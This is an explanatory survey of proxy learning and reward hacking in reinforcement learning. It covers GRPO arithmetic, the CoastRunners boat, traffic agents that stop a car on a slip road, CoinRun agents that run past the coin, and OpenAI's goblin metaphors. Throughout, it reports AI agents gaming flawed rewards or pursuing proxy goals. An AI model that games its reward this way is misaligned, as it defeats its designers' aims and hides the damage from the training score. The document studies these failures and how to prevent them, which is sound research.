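# Proxy learning in reinforcement learning: evidence from toy environments and production systems

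## Rewards, proxies and what counts as evidence

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Researchers have trained game players and simulated robots this way for decades, and developers now use it in the later stages of training chatbots. One recurring fault is proxy learning, in which the program picks up a habit that merely accompanied high scores in training and keeps it in situations where it no longer serves the designers' aims. For example, a game agent may run past a coin it was meant to collect and continue to the end of the level, or a chatbot may put goblins in its metaphors.

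The *policy* is the trained system, viewed as a rule that turns observations into actions or text. The *reward signal* is the number that determines which behaviour training reinforces. The *intended objective* is what the designers want, whether or not the reward signal captures it. A *proxy* is something that correlates with the objective or the reward in training but can diverge from it, and a *proxy feature* is a property of behaviour that serves as a proxy, such as moving right or mentioning goblins.

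### How reward strengthens what came before it

The simplest case has one situation and a handful of possible actions. *Multi-arm Bandits* (2022), a set of university lecture slides, gives the textbook rule. Each action a has a preference H(a), and the policy converts preferences into probabilities π(a), so that a larger preference means a more frequent action. Suppose the policy takes action A and receives reward R. Training then makes two changes:

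H(A) ← H(A) + α (R − R̄)(1 − π(A))

H(a) ← H(a) − α (R − R̄) π(a), for every other action a

Here α sets the size of the step and R̄ is the average reward so far. An action that earned more than the average becomes more likely, and the other actions become less likely. Adding four points to every reward doesn't change the updates, because the average also rises by four. The rule has no term for why a reward was high.

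With a language model the "action" is a whole answer, hundreds or thousands of tokens (word fragments) long. One complete answer or episode produced in training is a *rollout*. A common method here is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced and which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the "workhorse" for improving reasoning in language models. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and each answer i with reward r gets an *advantage*:

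A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean reward over a group of answers to the same prompt serves as R̄. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this mean estimates the reward the policy would normally get on that prompt. Training makes answers that score above the mean more likely and answers below it less likely.

Suppose a model produces a group of eight answers, the group size that *From Outcomes to Strategies* (2026) uses to train a model on mathematics. A right answer earns 1.0, and any answer containing a cooking metaphor earns an extra 0.1. The metaphor rule is artificial, but the proportions are realistic, since *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) gives 1.0 for correctness and 0.1 for good formatting. Four of the answers are right and four contain a metaphor, with no correlation between the two.

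| Rollouts | Correct | Metaphor | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | yes | 1.1 | +1.09 |
| 2 | yes | no | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| 2 | no | yes | 0.1 | −0.90 |
| 2 | no | no | 0.0 | −1.09 |

The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation about 0.50. Average the advantages over the four answers with a metaphor and the result is +0.10; over the four without, −0.10. For right and wrong answers the same averages are about +1 and −1. So the push on the metaphor is a tenth of the push on correctness, which sounds harmless, except that it points the same way in group after group. (DeepSeek's run drew on about 144,000 questions, with 64 answers to each.)

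The push toward metaphors grows as the policy improves. Suppose all eight answers are now right, and four still have a metaphor. The rewards are 1.1 and 1.0, the mean is 1.05, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The metaphor is now reinforced as strongly as correctness was before, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies whatever difference remains. A variant without that division would keep the push toward the metaphor at its old size.

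Training can make a feature more common even when the reward ignores it. Suppose there is no 0.1 bonus, and three of four right answers happen to contain a metaphor while only one of four wrong answers does. The advantages are +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, so answers with a metaphor average +0.5 and those without one average −0.5. Later groups will cancel this difference if it was a coincidence, but if metaphors and right answers go together for some lasting reason, metaphors will become more common as the model gets better at the task.

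GRPO, in its usual form, gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so training cannot tell the useful steps in an answer from the mistaken ones. *SAEPO* (2026) proposes token-by-token scores to address this limitation. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that if a solution goes down wrong alleys and still ends at the right answer, training reinforces the wrong alleys too. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". Scoring each step separately helps somewhat, and *DeepSeekMath* reports better results with step scores than with one score at the end. But this requires judging partial solutions, and Karpathy thinks nobody has found a dependable way to automate that.

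Many recipes also subtract a penalty proportional to the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The penalty slows wanted and unwanted changes alike. In the iterative version of DeepSeek's method, each new round takes the current policy as its reference, so the penalty does not discourage habits that the policy acquired in earlier rounds.

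### Where the score comes from

Before reinforcement learning, developers usually put a language model through *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains it to imitate chosen example outputs. *DeepSeekMath* writes both kinds of training as one formula with different weights. In reinforcement learning the weight on an output depends on its score, whereas in SFT every example has a weight of 1. A habit common in the examples therefore passes to the model with no reward involved. When the examples are rollouts from an earlier model, that model's common habits pass to the new one in this way.

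The score in reinforcement learning comes mostly from human preferences or automatic checks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard arrangement for each. For preferences, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which one they choose. In the usual form, the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is σ(s(a) − s(b)), where s is the reward model's score and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers then train the policy using s as the reward. Some developers use another AI model instead of people to compare the answers. For automatic checks, a program determines the score by running the code in a unit test or comparing the final answer with the known one.

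Different kinds of reward introduce different proxies. If people tended to approve of an authoritative tone, a reward model trained on their judgments can learn to score the tone. An automatic check evaluates only the result, so it passes a lucky guess or an invented derivation as long as the final answer is right. Wang and colleagues note that people often assume such checks are safe because tone doesn't affect them.

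*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the reward signal by behaving in ways the designers did not want. Karpathy gave an example, also in the interview with Patel, in which a language model graded a student model's solutions to mathematics problems during training. The rewards suddenly jumped to perfect. The solutions began sensibly but trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", a string that the grader happened to give full marks. He told the story from memory and there is no data to inspect, so it illustrates the term but is weak evidence for anything further.

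### A wrong reward, or a right reward and a wrong lesson

The faulty score in Karpathy's story is an example of *reward misspecification*, in which the reward signal itself favors something other than the intended objective. Wang and colleagues define it in terms of rankings. Let r* be the true objective, which nobody can write down, and r̃ the reward used in training. The reward is misspecified whenever r̃ does not rank outputs in the same order as r*. The cooking bonus fails this test because r̃ ranks a right answer with a metaphor above one without, even when the designers consider the two equally good.

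*Goal misgeneralization* can happen even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) consider an agent that is trained on a reward R and then placed in conditions unlike those of its training. It misgeneralizes if it earns little reward there because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward", R′. An agent that blunders into walls has lost its skill, which is a different failure. To make the distinction exact, they compare two explanations of the agent's path, one in which it pursues some goal and one in which it follows an arbitrary rule, and require that the goal explain the path better. Their coin agent meets this definition. It was rewarded only for getting the coin, but the coin was always at the right-hand end in training, and the agent learned to go right.

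According to Langosco and colleagues, this can occur only if training is varied enough to produce robust skill and a proxy tracks the objective in training but diverges from it later. Both conditions are common. Even when both hold, the policy might still learn the objective, but Langosco and colleagues expect it to often learn the proxy instead, because the proxy may rest on simpler features or give more frequent feedback.

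Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among terms "synonymous or closely related" to reward hacking. That grouping is too loose for sorting evidence, because the two problems need different fixes. A misspecified reward has to be corrected, and more varied training on it may only reinforce the flaw. With goal misgeneralization, the reward can stay as it is, but training has to include situations where the proxy and the objective favour different behaviour. A practical test is to work out how the original reward would score the unwanted behaviour in the situation where it occurred. A high score points to misspecification and a low one to misgeneralization, as with the coin agent, which would score zero for running past its coin.

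The test gives no clear answer when the reward never applied in the situation. This is partly true of the goblin case. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a reward for one ChatGPT personality favoured creature metaphors. That is misspecification, but the metaphors also appeared in answers without that personality.

### Three claims

OpenAI published that account on 29 April 2026. The following week, a post on the forum LessWrong, *the goblins are the paperclips*, argued that it confirmed a long-standing assertion about reinforcement learning. According to the post, earlier work had shown this mostly in "toy environments", if at all, and sceptics could dismiss those results as "artifacts of scale". The post's one-sentence statement of the assertion contains three claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

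*Acquisition* is the claim that policies learn proxy features. To support it, an experimenter has to show that the reward made the feature more frequent, and that the policy was not simply pursuing the objective in a way that happens to include the feature. The arithmetic above makes acquisition unsurprising, but the strength of the effect in any real system has to be measured.

*Transfer* is the claim that the features appear where the reward was not applied. One reason to expect this is that a single network produces all of a model's answers, so training it on one kind of prompt can change its answers to others. The features can also spread when developers reuse rollouts containing them as SFT examples. OpenAI warns that a habit rewarded in one setting may turn up in others, and mentions reuse of outputs as one way this can happen. Counting the features in unrewarded conditions cannot show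 which of these two routes produced them.

*Persistence* is the claim that the features remain when the original objective is inactive, for instance after the developer has withdrawn the reward or retired the product setting that it served. This is trivially true of a policy that gets no further training, so the useful test is whether the feature survives *more* training without the old reward, or appears in a successor model. The eight rollouts suggest that it could. If the bonus is removed and metaphors have no connection with correctness, the average advantage of answers with a metaphor is zero, so training pushes the metaphor neither up nor down. Fresh SFT data, or a penalty for moving away from an older model, might still weaken the habit, so persistence needs to be measured too.

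### Toy, production and mixed evidence

The evidence on these claims differs most importantly in whether the flaw was introduced deliberately. In a *toy environment*, a small task built for research, the experimenters chose or planted the proxy themselves, as Langosco and colleagues did when they placed the coin at the end of every level. In a *production system*, meaning a model trained for release or the pipeline that makes it, developers introduced the flaw by accident while trying to build something that worked. OpenAI, for example, says it "unknowingly" gave high rewards for creature metaphors. Experiments with planted flaws can show what training does with a proxy once one exists, but not how often ordinary engineering produces one.

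Toy environments are usually studied with small models, so it is easy to confuse a toy task with a small model. The coin agent, for example, is a game-playing network much smaller than a commercial language model. But "toy" describes the task, not the network, and a very large model could also be put into an environment with a planted flaw. The result would address the objection about scale but not the one about artificiality.

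Whether the model was trained for release also matters. Training for release involves many stages and many rewards at once, any of which might suppress or amplify a proxy, whereas a research run typically has one reward and ends with the experiment.

Toy results are much easier for outsiders to check. Langosco and colleagues published their environments and training code, so anyone who doubts the result can move the coin and train again. In the goblin case, outsiders could count creatures in ChatGPT's answers, but the reward scores, rollouts and SFT data belong to OpenAI, which is the only source on what caused the habit.

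Some experiments fall between toy environments and production systems. A developer uses environments from its production pipeline to train an experimental model that it does not intend to release. The model can be large and the environments can contain flaws that engineers left by accident, while researchers can still change something and repeat the training. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the researchers helped the model. If they told it in advance which flaws to look for, the run can still show what happens after a policy exploits them, but it is weak evidence that the policy would have found them unaided. Developers normally keep the environments private, so outsiders can check little more than they can with a released product.

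## Hand-written rewards: a boat race and four simulators

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course (OpenAI, *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016). OpenAI used this score as the reward, assuming that a boat with a high score would also be racing well.

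The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. OpenAI doesn't say how many players or games that average covers, and people trying to win a race are a weak baseline for how many targets can be hit. OpenAI also reports a more useful comparison: circling scored more points than a boat could get by completing the course normally. This is a case of reward misspecification, because the agent learned the task well as the score defined it.

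The boat race is very different from a production system, but nobody put the flaw in its reward deliberately. OpenAI used the game's existing scoring rule because it looked reasonable.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article, attribute the boat's behaviour to bad *reward shaping*. Shaping means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal, usually because it would reach the goal too rarely to learn from that alone. There is a known way to do this without changing which behaviour is best. The designer assigns every position a potential Φ, such as the distance already covered along the course, and rewards each move by the change in potential:

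bonus = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

A boat that drives in a circle returns to the potential it started with, so its gains and losses cancel. (The formula needs a small correction if later rewards count for less than earlier ones.) The CoastRunners targets instead gave the boat the same points again on every circuit.

### Sixty anecdotes and no rate

Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 cases of this kind from existing lists and contributions by other researchers. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, but the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, a simulated robot learning to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground by exploiting a simulator bug.

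The collection is good evidence that hand-written rewards go wrong in many ways. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) observe that most of the cases involve an over-optimistic reward, meaning one that is at least as large at every step as the reward the designer really wanted. They trace this to two mistakes. Designers misjudge how small rewards add up, as with the boat's targets, or they fail to foresee which actions will earn the most, as with the simulator bug.

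But the collection cannot be used to estimate how often hand-written rewards go wrong, because researchers submit only the failures they noticed and thought worth reporting. It leaves out successes, such as a robot that stacked its blocks correctly, and failures too subtle to notice. Sixty cases would be unsurprising whether one reward in three had a serious loophole or only one in a thousand.

A rate requires a defined set of attempts, including the successful ones. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, produced such a set artificially. They generated small environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, and drew two reward functions at random for each. One served as the true reward R₀. They then blended it with the other, R₁, to make a series of proxies at increasing distances from the truth:

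R_t = (1 − t) R₀ + t R₁, with t between 0 and 1

For each proxy, they computed policies that optimised it more and less strongly, and checked whether the true reward first rose and then fell. It did in 19.3 percent of the experiments, counting any fall, however slight. This is a real rate, but it comes from tiny environments with randomly drawn rewards, whereas engineers choose theirs deliberately. It would also change with a different mix of grids and blends, so it is a poor guide to how likely a new hand-written reward is to fail as the boat race's did.

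Krakovna and colleagues also argued that a slightly wrong reward could become more harmful as learning algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. Anecdotes cannot test this claim, because a test has to keep the flawed reward fixed and vary the agent's ability.

### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied flawed rewards in four simulators. For each task they wrote a *true reward*, a formula representing the intended objective, and one or more flawed versions of it. They trained agents on a flawed reward and then scored the results with both formulas, whereas OpenAI had only the score from the flawed reward for the boat race.

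In the traffic simulator, the agent controls a few cars among many simulated human drivers, and the true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration. In the epidemic simulator, the agent sets the level of COVID-19 restrictions, and the true reward balances health, the economy and political cost. In the third simulator, the agent gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies. Its true reward combines points with smooth movement.

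Pan and colleagues sorted the flaws into three kinds. A reward with a *misweighting* flaw includes the right considerations but gives one too much or too little weight. A reward with an *ontological* flaw uses a different quantity to stand for the thing the designer cares about. A reward with a *scope* flaw measures the right thing over too small an area or time. They then trained policy networks of different sizes on each flawed reward. The largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest, depending on the simulator.

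| Simulator | Flaw in the training reward | Kind | Did larger networks lower the true reward? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Mean velocity replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
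| Epidemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces financial cost | Ontological | Yes | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for movement too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Extra penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |

With five of the nine flawed rewards, larger networks earned a lower true reward, and in four of those five the behaviour changed abruptly at some network size. The researchers introduced the flaws deliberately, so five out of nine is not a failure rate for ordinary engineering. Three of the four ontological flaws did harm, compared with one of the four misweighting flaws, but there are too few cases to rank the kinds of flaw.

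The experiment supports Krakovna and colleagues' prediction by showing, in a form that others can check, that a more capable agent can serve the designer worse under the same reward. It tests only whether agents learn a proxy. Pan and colleagues scored the agents on their training tasks, so the results do not show whether a learned proxy would transfer to other conditions or persist under a new reward.

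### How stopping one car raises the average speed

In the clearest of the harmful cases, the agent controls a car that has to merge from a slip road onto a motorway full of cars controlled by a model of human driving. The designer wants short commutes, but the training reward is the mean velocity of all the cars. Agents with smaller networks merged, while those with larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road and leave it there.

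A calculation with invented numbers shows why stopping scores well. Nine cars are on the motorway and one is on the slip road, each with a kilometre to go. If the tenth car merges, the others have to brake for it, and all ten travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other nine carry on at 25 metres per second, and the stopped car gets through after five minutes.

| | The car merges | The car stops |
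|---|---|---|
| Speed of each motorway car | 20 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the tenth car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| **Mean velocity while all ten are on the road** | **20 m/s** | **22.5 m/s** |
| Journey time of each motorway car | 50 s | 40 s |
| Journey time of the tenth car | 50 s | 300 s |
| **Mean journey time** | **50 s** | **66 s** |

Stopping raises the mean velocity by an eighth and the mean journey time by almost a third. It therefore earns a higher training reward than merging but a lower true reward.

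The two averages give different results because a stopped car can lower mean velocity only so far but can raise mean journey time without limit. Stopping one car lowers the total of the ten speeds by at most 20 metres per second, since its speed cannot fall below zero. The other nine make up for that loss if each gains more than about 2.2 metres per second, and here each gains 5. The mean journey becomes longer than before once the stopped car has taken more than 140 seconds, and every further second it takes lengthens the mean. In the simulator, fresh traffic keeps arriving on the motorway, so there are always fast cars to keep the mean velocity high while cars on the slip road wait.

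Mean velocity was still a sensible measure. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compared it with commute time under a standard model of human driving and found, as expected, that higher speeds accompanied shorter commutes. The two measures diverge when a car stops indefinitely on a slip road. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so ordinary traffic contains almost no examples of it, but the agent's training led it to that situation.

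Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this observation. They start from a *base policy*, some reasonable existing way of doing the task. A proxy R̃ qualifies as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward R in the situations that the base policy encounters. Hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for R̃ ends up with less true reward than the base policy:

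J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

where J is the reward a policy can expect over time. This is a stricter standard than comparing large networks with small ones, because it asks whether the designers would have done better not to train on the proxy at all.

They applied it to three of Pan and colleagues' simulators. Each policy began training as an imitation of the base policy, so the traffic agent, for instance, could already drive much as people do. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. All the values are negative, so those nearer zero are better.

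| Simulator | Base policy | After training on the flawed reward | After training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

Training with the flawed rewards made tolerable policies much worse. Training in the same simulators with a correct reward improved the starting policies, which is strong evidence that the flawed rewards caused the behaviour, rather than the learning method. The results are weak evidence of how often hacking occurs, because Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the training settings to make sure that it would, so that they could test ways of preventing it.

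In the insulin simulator, Pan and colleagues treated financial cost as the true reward and health risk as the flawed proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the roles, treating the patient's health as the true reward and using a proxy that put too much weight on saving money. Both setups produced harm. The "true" reward in a simulator is only the formula the experimenters chose to represent what people want, and when two aims conflict, pursuing either one alone will damage the other.

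In Pan and colleagues' epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions early, before many people were visibly ill, and so kept intensive-care use low without very strict rules later. Many epidemiologists would approve of this policy, but it counts as a failure because the true reward includes a political penalty for restrictions that come before the public can see a reason for them, and the training reward left that penalty out.

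Researchers have continued to use these simulators. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used them to test a method for repairing flawed rewards, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the traffic and epidemic tasks again. Such papers make the original effects more credible, but repeated reports of the same loophole, such as a car blocking a slip road, don't count as independent cases.

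### Sudden and gradual changes

Pan and colleagues call the abrupt shifts *phase transitions*, the physicists' term for changes such as water freezing. When the network grows past some threshold, the policy's behaviour changes qualitatively and the true reward drops sharply. On the slip road, cars merge when the network is below the threshold and stop when it is above. A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have no reason to expect a larger one to stop the cars.

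One likely reason for the abrupt shift is that a car has few good options between merging properly and not merging at all. A car that creeps into traffic may hold up the motorway for longer than one that merges briskly, so it could score worse than a car that does either. Insulin doses, by contrast, can change gradually, and insulin is the only harmful case in which Pan and colleagues found no sudden shift.

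Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar contrast when they varied the strength of a KL penalty for distance from the base policy, rather than network size. In traffic, raising the penalty coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.00025 improved the median true reward from −45.72 thousand to −1.33 thousand, which was better than the base policy. The insulin results improved more gradually, from about −460 to −270 to −155 to −84 thousand, as the coefficient rose tenfold from 0.0015 to 0.015. The insulin task reverses the roles of the rewards in Pan and colleagues' version, so this is not a replication. It does suggest that abruptness depends partly on the task, and that factors other than network size can move a policy across a threshold.

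Karwowski and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of why a proxy can help at first and then do harm. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so its expected reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies. The achievable frequencies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Training on a proxy moves the policy through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the proxy resembles the true reward, both rise. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it. The new direction still raises the proxy, but it may lower the true reward. A small difference between two rewards can also put their best policies at different corners of the solid.

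The argument applies exactly to the small environments that Karwowski and colleagues studied, where they could compute the best policies directly. Neural networks trained in a traffic simulator change less regularly as they are optimised. Still, the argument shows that performance can drop sharply when the proxy is only slightly wrong, if there is enough optimisation to reach an edge.

Abrupt shifts make it hard to predict a large agent's behaviour from that of small ones. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed a monitoring task in which a detector flags policies that behave abnormally compared with one that people already trust. The approach depends on having a trustworthy policy, and it detects the change after training has produced it.

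### Four harmless flaws, and other kinds of capability

The remaining four flawed rewards did no harm as networks grew. Even for the largest networks in the experiment, they favoured much the same behaviour as the true rewards. An agent that pays too little attention to acceleration can still get everyone home promptly, and one whose reward understates the harm to health still has a reason to limit infections.

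In Riverraid, larger agents did better on the true reward even though their training reward penalised shooting, which is central to the game. This is probably because greater capacity improves ordinary skill as well as the ability to exploit a flaw, and in Riverraid the gain in skill mattered more. An imperfect reward can therefore be good enough for a larger agent to perform better at the intended task, so greater capability does not always make a proxy harmful.

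"Harmless" here means only that increasing the network's size did no damage. Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. With the Riverraid reward that penalised movement too little, more training steps raised the flawed reward and lowered the true one. A developer who had tested this reward only with larger networks would have judged it safe.

The second measure was the precision of the agent's actions. In the traffic simulator, Pan and colleagues rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size, which they then reduced. With finer control, agents trained on mean velocity earned about the same training reward but less true reward. The third measure was the quality of observations. Pan and colleagues increased the amount of random testing in the simulated epidemic, which gave the agent a more accurate picture of infections. The training reward again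 stayed roughly level, while the true reward fell slightly.

These last two results are weaker evidence that capable agents exploit flaws. An agent that exploits a flawed reward should score higher on it, as the circling boat did, and these agents showed no clear gain. The results do show that policies can earn similar training rewards while differing considerably in what the designer cares about. If better information or finer control moves an agent from one such policy to a worse one, the training reward, which designers usually use to measure progress, will not reveal the loss. These experiments leave open whether the pattern extends to large language models, since all the agents were small networks with a formula for a reward.

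## CoinRun: a correct reward and a wrong goal

Pan and colleagues gave their agents flawed rewards and scored them on the tasks they had trained on, whereas Langosco and colleagues trained theirs with a correct reward and then changed the task. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game from Procgen, a collection of games that generate new levels automatically. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode.

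During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agent practised on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, so it could not succeed by memorizing a few routes. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained from different random starting points behaved the same way.

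An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by chance, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. The real agent missed it less often, which suggests the coin had some influence on its path. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in the DeepMind paper *Goal Misgeneralization* and found almost no influence. Over 1,000 episodes, their agent earned nearly the same average reward whether or not the coin was visible. The coin therefore attracted the agent weakly at most.

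### Testing whether a policy has a goal

The formal definition of goal misgeneralization compares two explanations of the agent's path: the agent is pursuing a goal, or it is following a fixed rule. Langosco and colleagues call such a rule a *device*, meaning that it maps each observation to an action regardless of where the actions lead.

Let τ be the path, meaning the sequence of situations and actions. Each explanation assigns τ a probability, averaged over all the goals or rules that the agent might have:

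p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R), summed over possible rewards R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d), summed over possible rules d

The weights η represent how plausible each reward or rule was before anyone saw the path. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of the intended reward R in the new conditions and p_agt(τ) is, on average, greater than p_dev(τ). The same quantities can help identify the *behavioural objective* R′, the reward the agent appears to pursue, because rewards that make the path more probable are better candidates.

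Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. Every accessible square was a possible goal, and the rules depended only on the kind of square in front of the agent. The table gives negative logarithms of the two probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Goal explanation | Rule explanation | Probability that the policy has a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
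| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition classifies all four correctly, including the agent that competently goes to the wrong place. But Langosco and colleagues scripted these paths, so the table tests the definition, not a trained network. They did not do the calculation for CoinRun, and they acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The claim that the CoinRun agent has a goal is based on its skilful play on the way to the end of the level, and on further experiments to identify the goal.

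### Why the actor and the critic learned different proxies

An agent that always runs to the end of the level might be trying to move right, or it might be trying to reach the wall. To distinguish these possibilities, Langosco and colleagues examined the two parts of their agent separately. Its training method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward remains. During training, moves that turn out better than the critic predicted become more frequent. After training, the actor chooses moves without using the critic.

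The critic was tested on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic had learned to associate reward with the end of the level.

They then made the end wall permeable. The agent kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. If the actor had learned to seek what the critic valued, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it, since the critic's prediction peaked just before the agent reached the wall in the example they plot. The actor's proxy was therefore moving right, and the critic's was being at the wall.

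Langosco and colleagues attribute the mismatch to different *inductive biases*, meaning tendencies to learn some patterns more readily than others. They did not isolate the cause, but it may be that the critic and actor have different jobs. The critic predicts reward, and in training the end wall was a reliable sign that 10 points were close. The actor chooses moves, and moving right was nearly always a good choice, with or without a wall in view. The two proxies could not conflict during training, because every successful episode ended at the coin and the agent never got beyond the wall.

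A better critic would therefore not guarantee better behaviour, since the actor could keep its own proxy even if the critic learned the true value of each situation. This mismatch between actor and critic cannot arise in GRPO, which has no critic.

### Corners, colours and keys

An agent in a maze also learned to rely on position. The agent was a mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the cheese at random places inside a square region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still used position as a proxy until the region was quite large.

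In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of one of these agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, and it reached the cheese in about 71 percent of them. They could predict the outcome with 82 percent accuracy from only three distances, such as the distance between the cheese and the fork in the route. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close.

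They also found 11 channels, out of 128 in a middle layer, that tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. The move changed in only 11 percent when the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. So the network used the cheese's position, but it also tended to go to the corner, and the layout of the maze affected which tendency prevailed. The network trained with the cheese in a completely fixed position may have relied more on the corner.

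In a second maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line placed at random, so its position was not a clue. They then gave the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The agent seems to have preferred colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why agents preferred the gem to the line (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). They noticed that the original game shrank its images before passing them to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw, but their first agent still preferred the gem.

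The explanation lay mainly in how the images encode colour. An agent receives separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. On a black background, the objects appear as follows:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

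An agent that learned to find the yellow line through the green channel cannot detect a red line, so it goes to the gem. When offered a red line and a green line, roughly half the agents chose each. The agents differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Their choice between the two lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how strongly they preferred the gem to the red line. The supposed preference for colour over shape therefore depended largely on which channel each agent happened to learn to use.

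In the last of the four environments, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Unlike the coin's position, the number of keys was never a perfect proxy for the objective, since a key earned no reward in training until the agent used it.

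### Adding levels that separate the goals

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels, agents ran past it far less often, and more randomization reduced the failure further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

The threshold can be higher or lower than 2 percent in other games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three similar maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the proxy and the true goal require different behaviour. With ordinary training, agents in two of the games kept pursuing the proxy until the share reached about 10 percent. In the third, about 1 percent was enough to prevent this.

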